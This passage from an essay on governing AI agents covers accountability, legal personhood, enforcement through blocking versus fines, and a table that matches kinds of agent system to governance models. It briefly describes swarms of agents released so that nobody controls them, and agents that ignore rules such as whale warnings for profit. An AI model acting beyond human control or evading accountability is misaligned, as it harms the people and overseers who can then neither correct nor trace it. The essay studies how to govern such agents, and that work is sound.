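The word "tribe" may suggest more than is there, though. *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, on Cal Newport's blog, describes an agent as a program that prompts a language model in a loop. That is accurate, but a simple loop can still produce complicated group behaviour. An experiment with fresh copies that have never seen the message board would tell us more. If they invent the same commands and badges on their own, the customs come from the weights. If they adopt them only after reading the board, and keep them once the original agents have gone, the group has something like a culture.

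### Who answers for an agent

Courts, markets and governments mostly assume that their members can be held accountable for their actions. For example, a judge who takes bribes can go to prison. Carichon and colleagues note that AI agents can't be held individually accountable for their outputs in this way, especially when several act under one authority.

In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan writes that the law has treated some things other than people as legal persons for two thousand years, including Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. They have all acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act without legal status, and sometimes without any identifiable person behind them. Rajagopalan concludes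 that making them legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the law should concentrate on enforcement.

A defender of institutions could answer that some rules work without having anyone to punish. A bank's software refuses a transfer from an empty account whatever the sender intends, and software can likewise refuse an agent's request or let its access expire. Rules that block an action work on any agent that can't bypass them, while deterrence requires someone who would mind the penalty, which for now usually means the agent's owner.

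A fishing company might use AI agents to control its boats. If ignoring a whale warning earns $5,000 and the authorities catch one offender in five, the fine has to exceed $25,000 to remove the profit. Such a fine gives the company a reason to change its agents' instructions only if the authorities can trace the boat to the company. An agent's identity therefore has to be linked to a person or firm that can pay.

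Broader proposals also depend on this link. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) treats safety as a property of both individual models and the institutions that agents inhabit. *Governance by Design* (2026) specifies 16 institutions for an internet-wide society of agents, meant to keep order among the agents and keep people in control of them. A web shop doesn't need all of these institutions, but it does need to know whose agent it is dealing with.

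Some agents may have no owner to trace. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* describes meetings with people, some with considerable resources, who intend to release swarms of agents that nobody controls, and compares this to introducing a new species into an ecosystem. Neither a body nor a firm is a good model for such agents. Fines and contracts won't work on them, so the remaining options are to detect them, block them and cut off their computing power.

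### Which model fits which system

Many systems need more than one model. A company might run its coding subagents like cells, and deal with a supplier's agents through contracts.

| Kind of system | Model that fits best | What to borrow | What doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived subagents with one operator | Body | Clean restarts, limits on copying, automatic expiry | Evolved restraint, since nothing selected these agents to cooperate |
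| A large team on a long project for one operator | Firm, with the body's safeguards for each subagent | Clear authority, a direct route for warnings, a named person who answers for the result | Wages, resignation and dismissal |
| Agents that work for several clients | Contracts between firms, with mutual checking as in an insect colony | Audits, agreed shares, penalties that fall on the owners | A common boss, and the assumption of shared goals |
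| Long-lived peers with shared memory | Tribe | Attention to customs and shared records, and tests with newcomers | The assumption that removing the leaders ends the problem |
| AI systems that audit companies or governments | Public institutions | Separate roles, different models, human officeholders | The idea that it doesn't matter who fills a role |
| Agents with no identifiable owner | Invasive species | Detection, blocking, loss of computing power | Contracts, fines and appeals to an operator |
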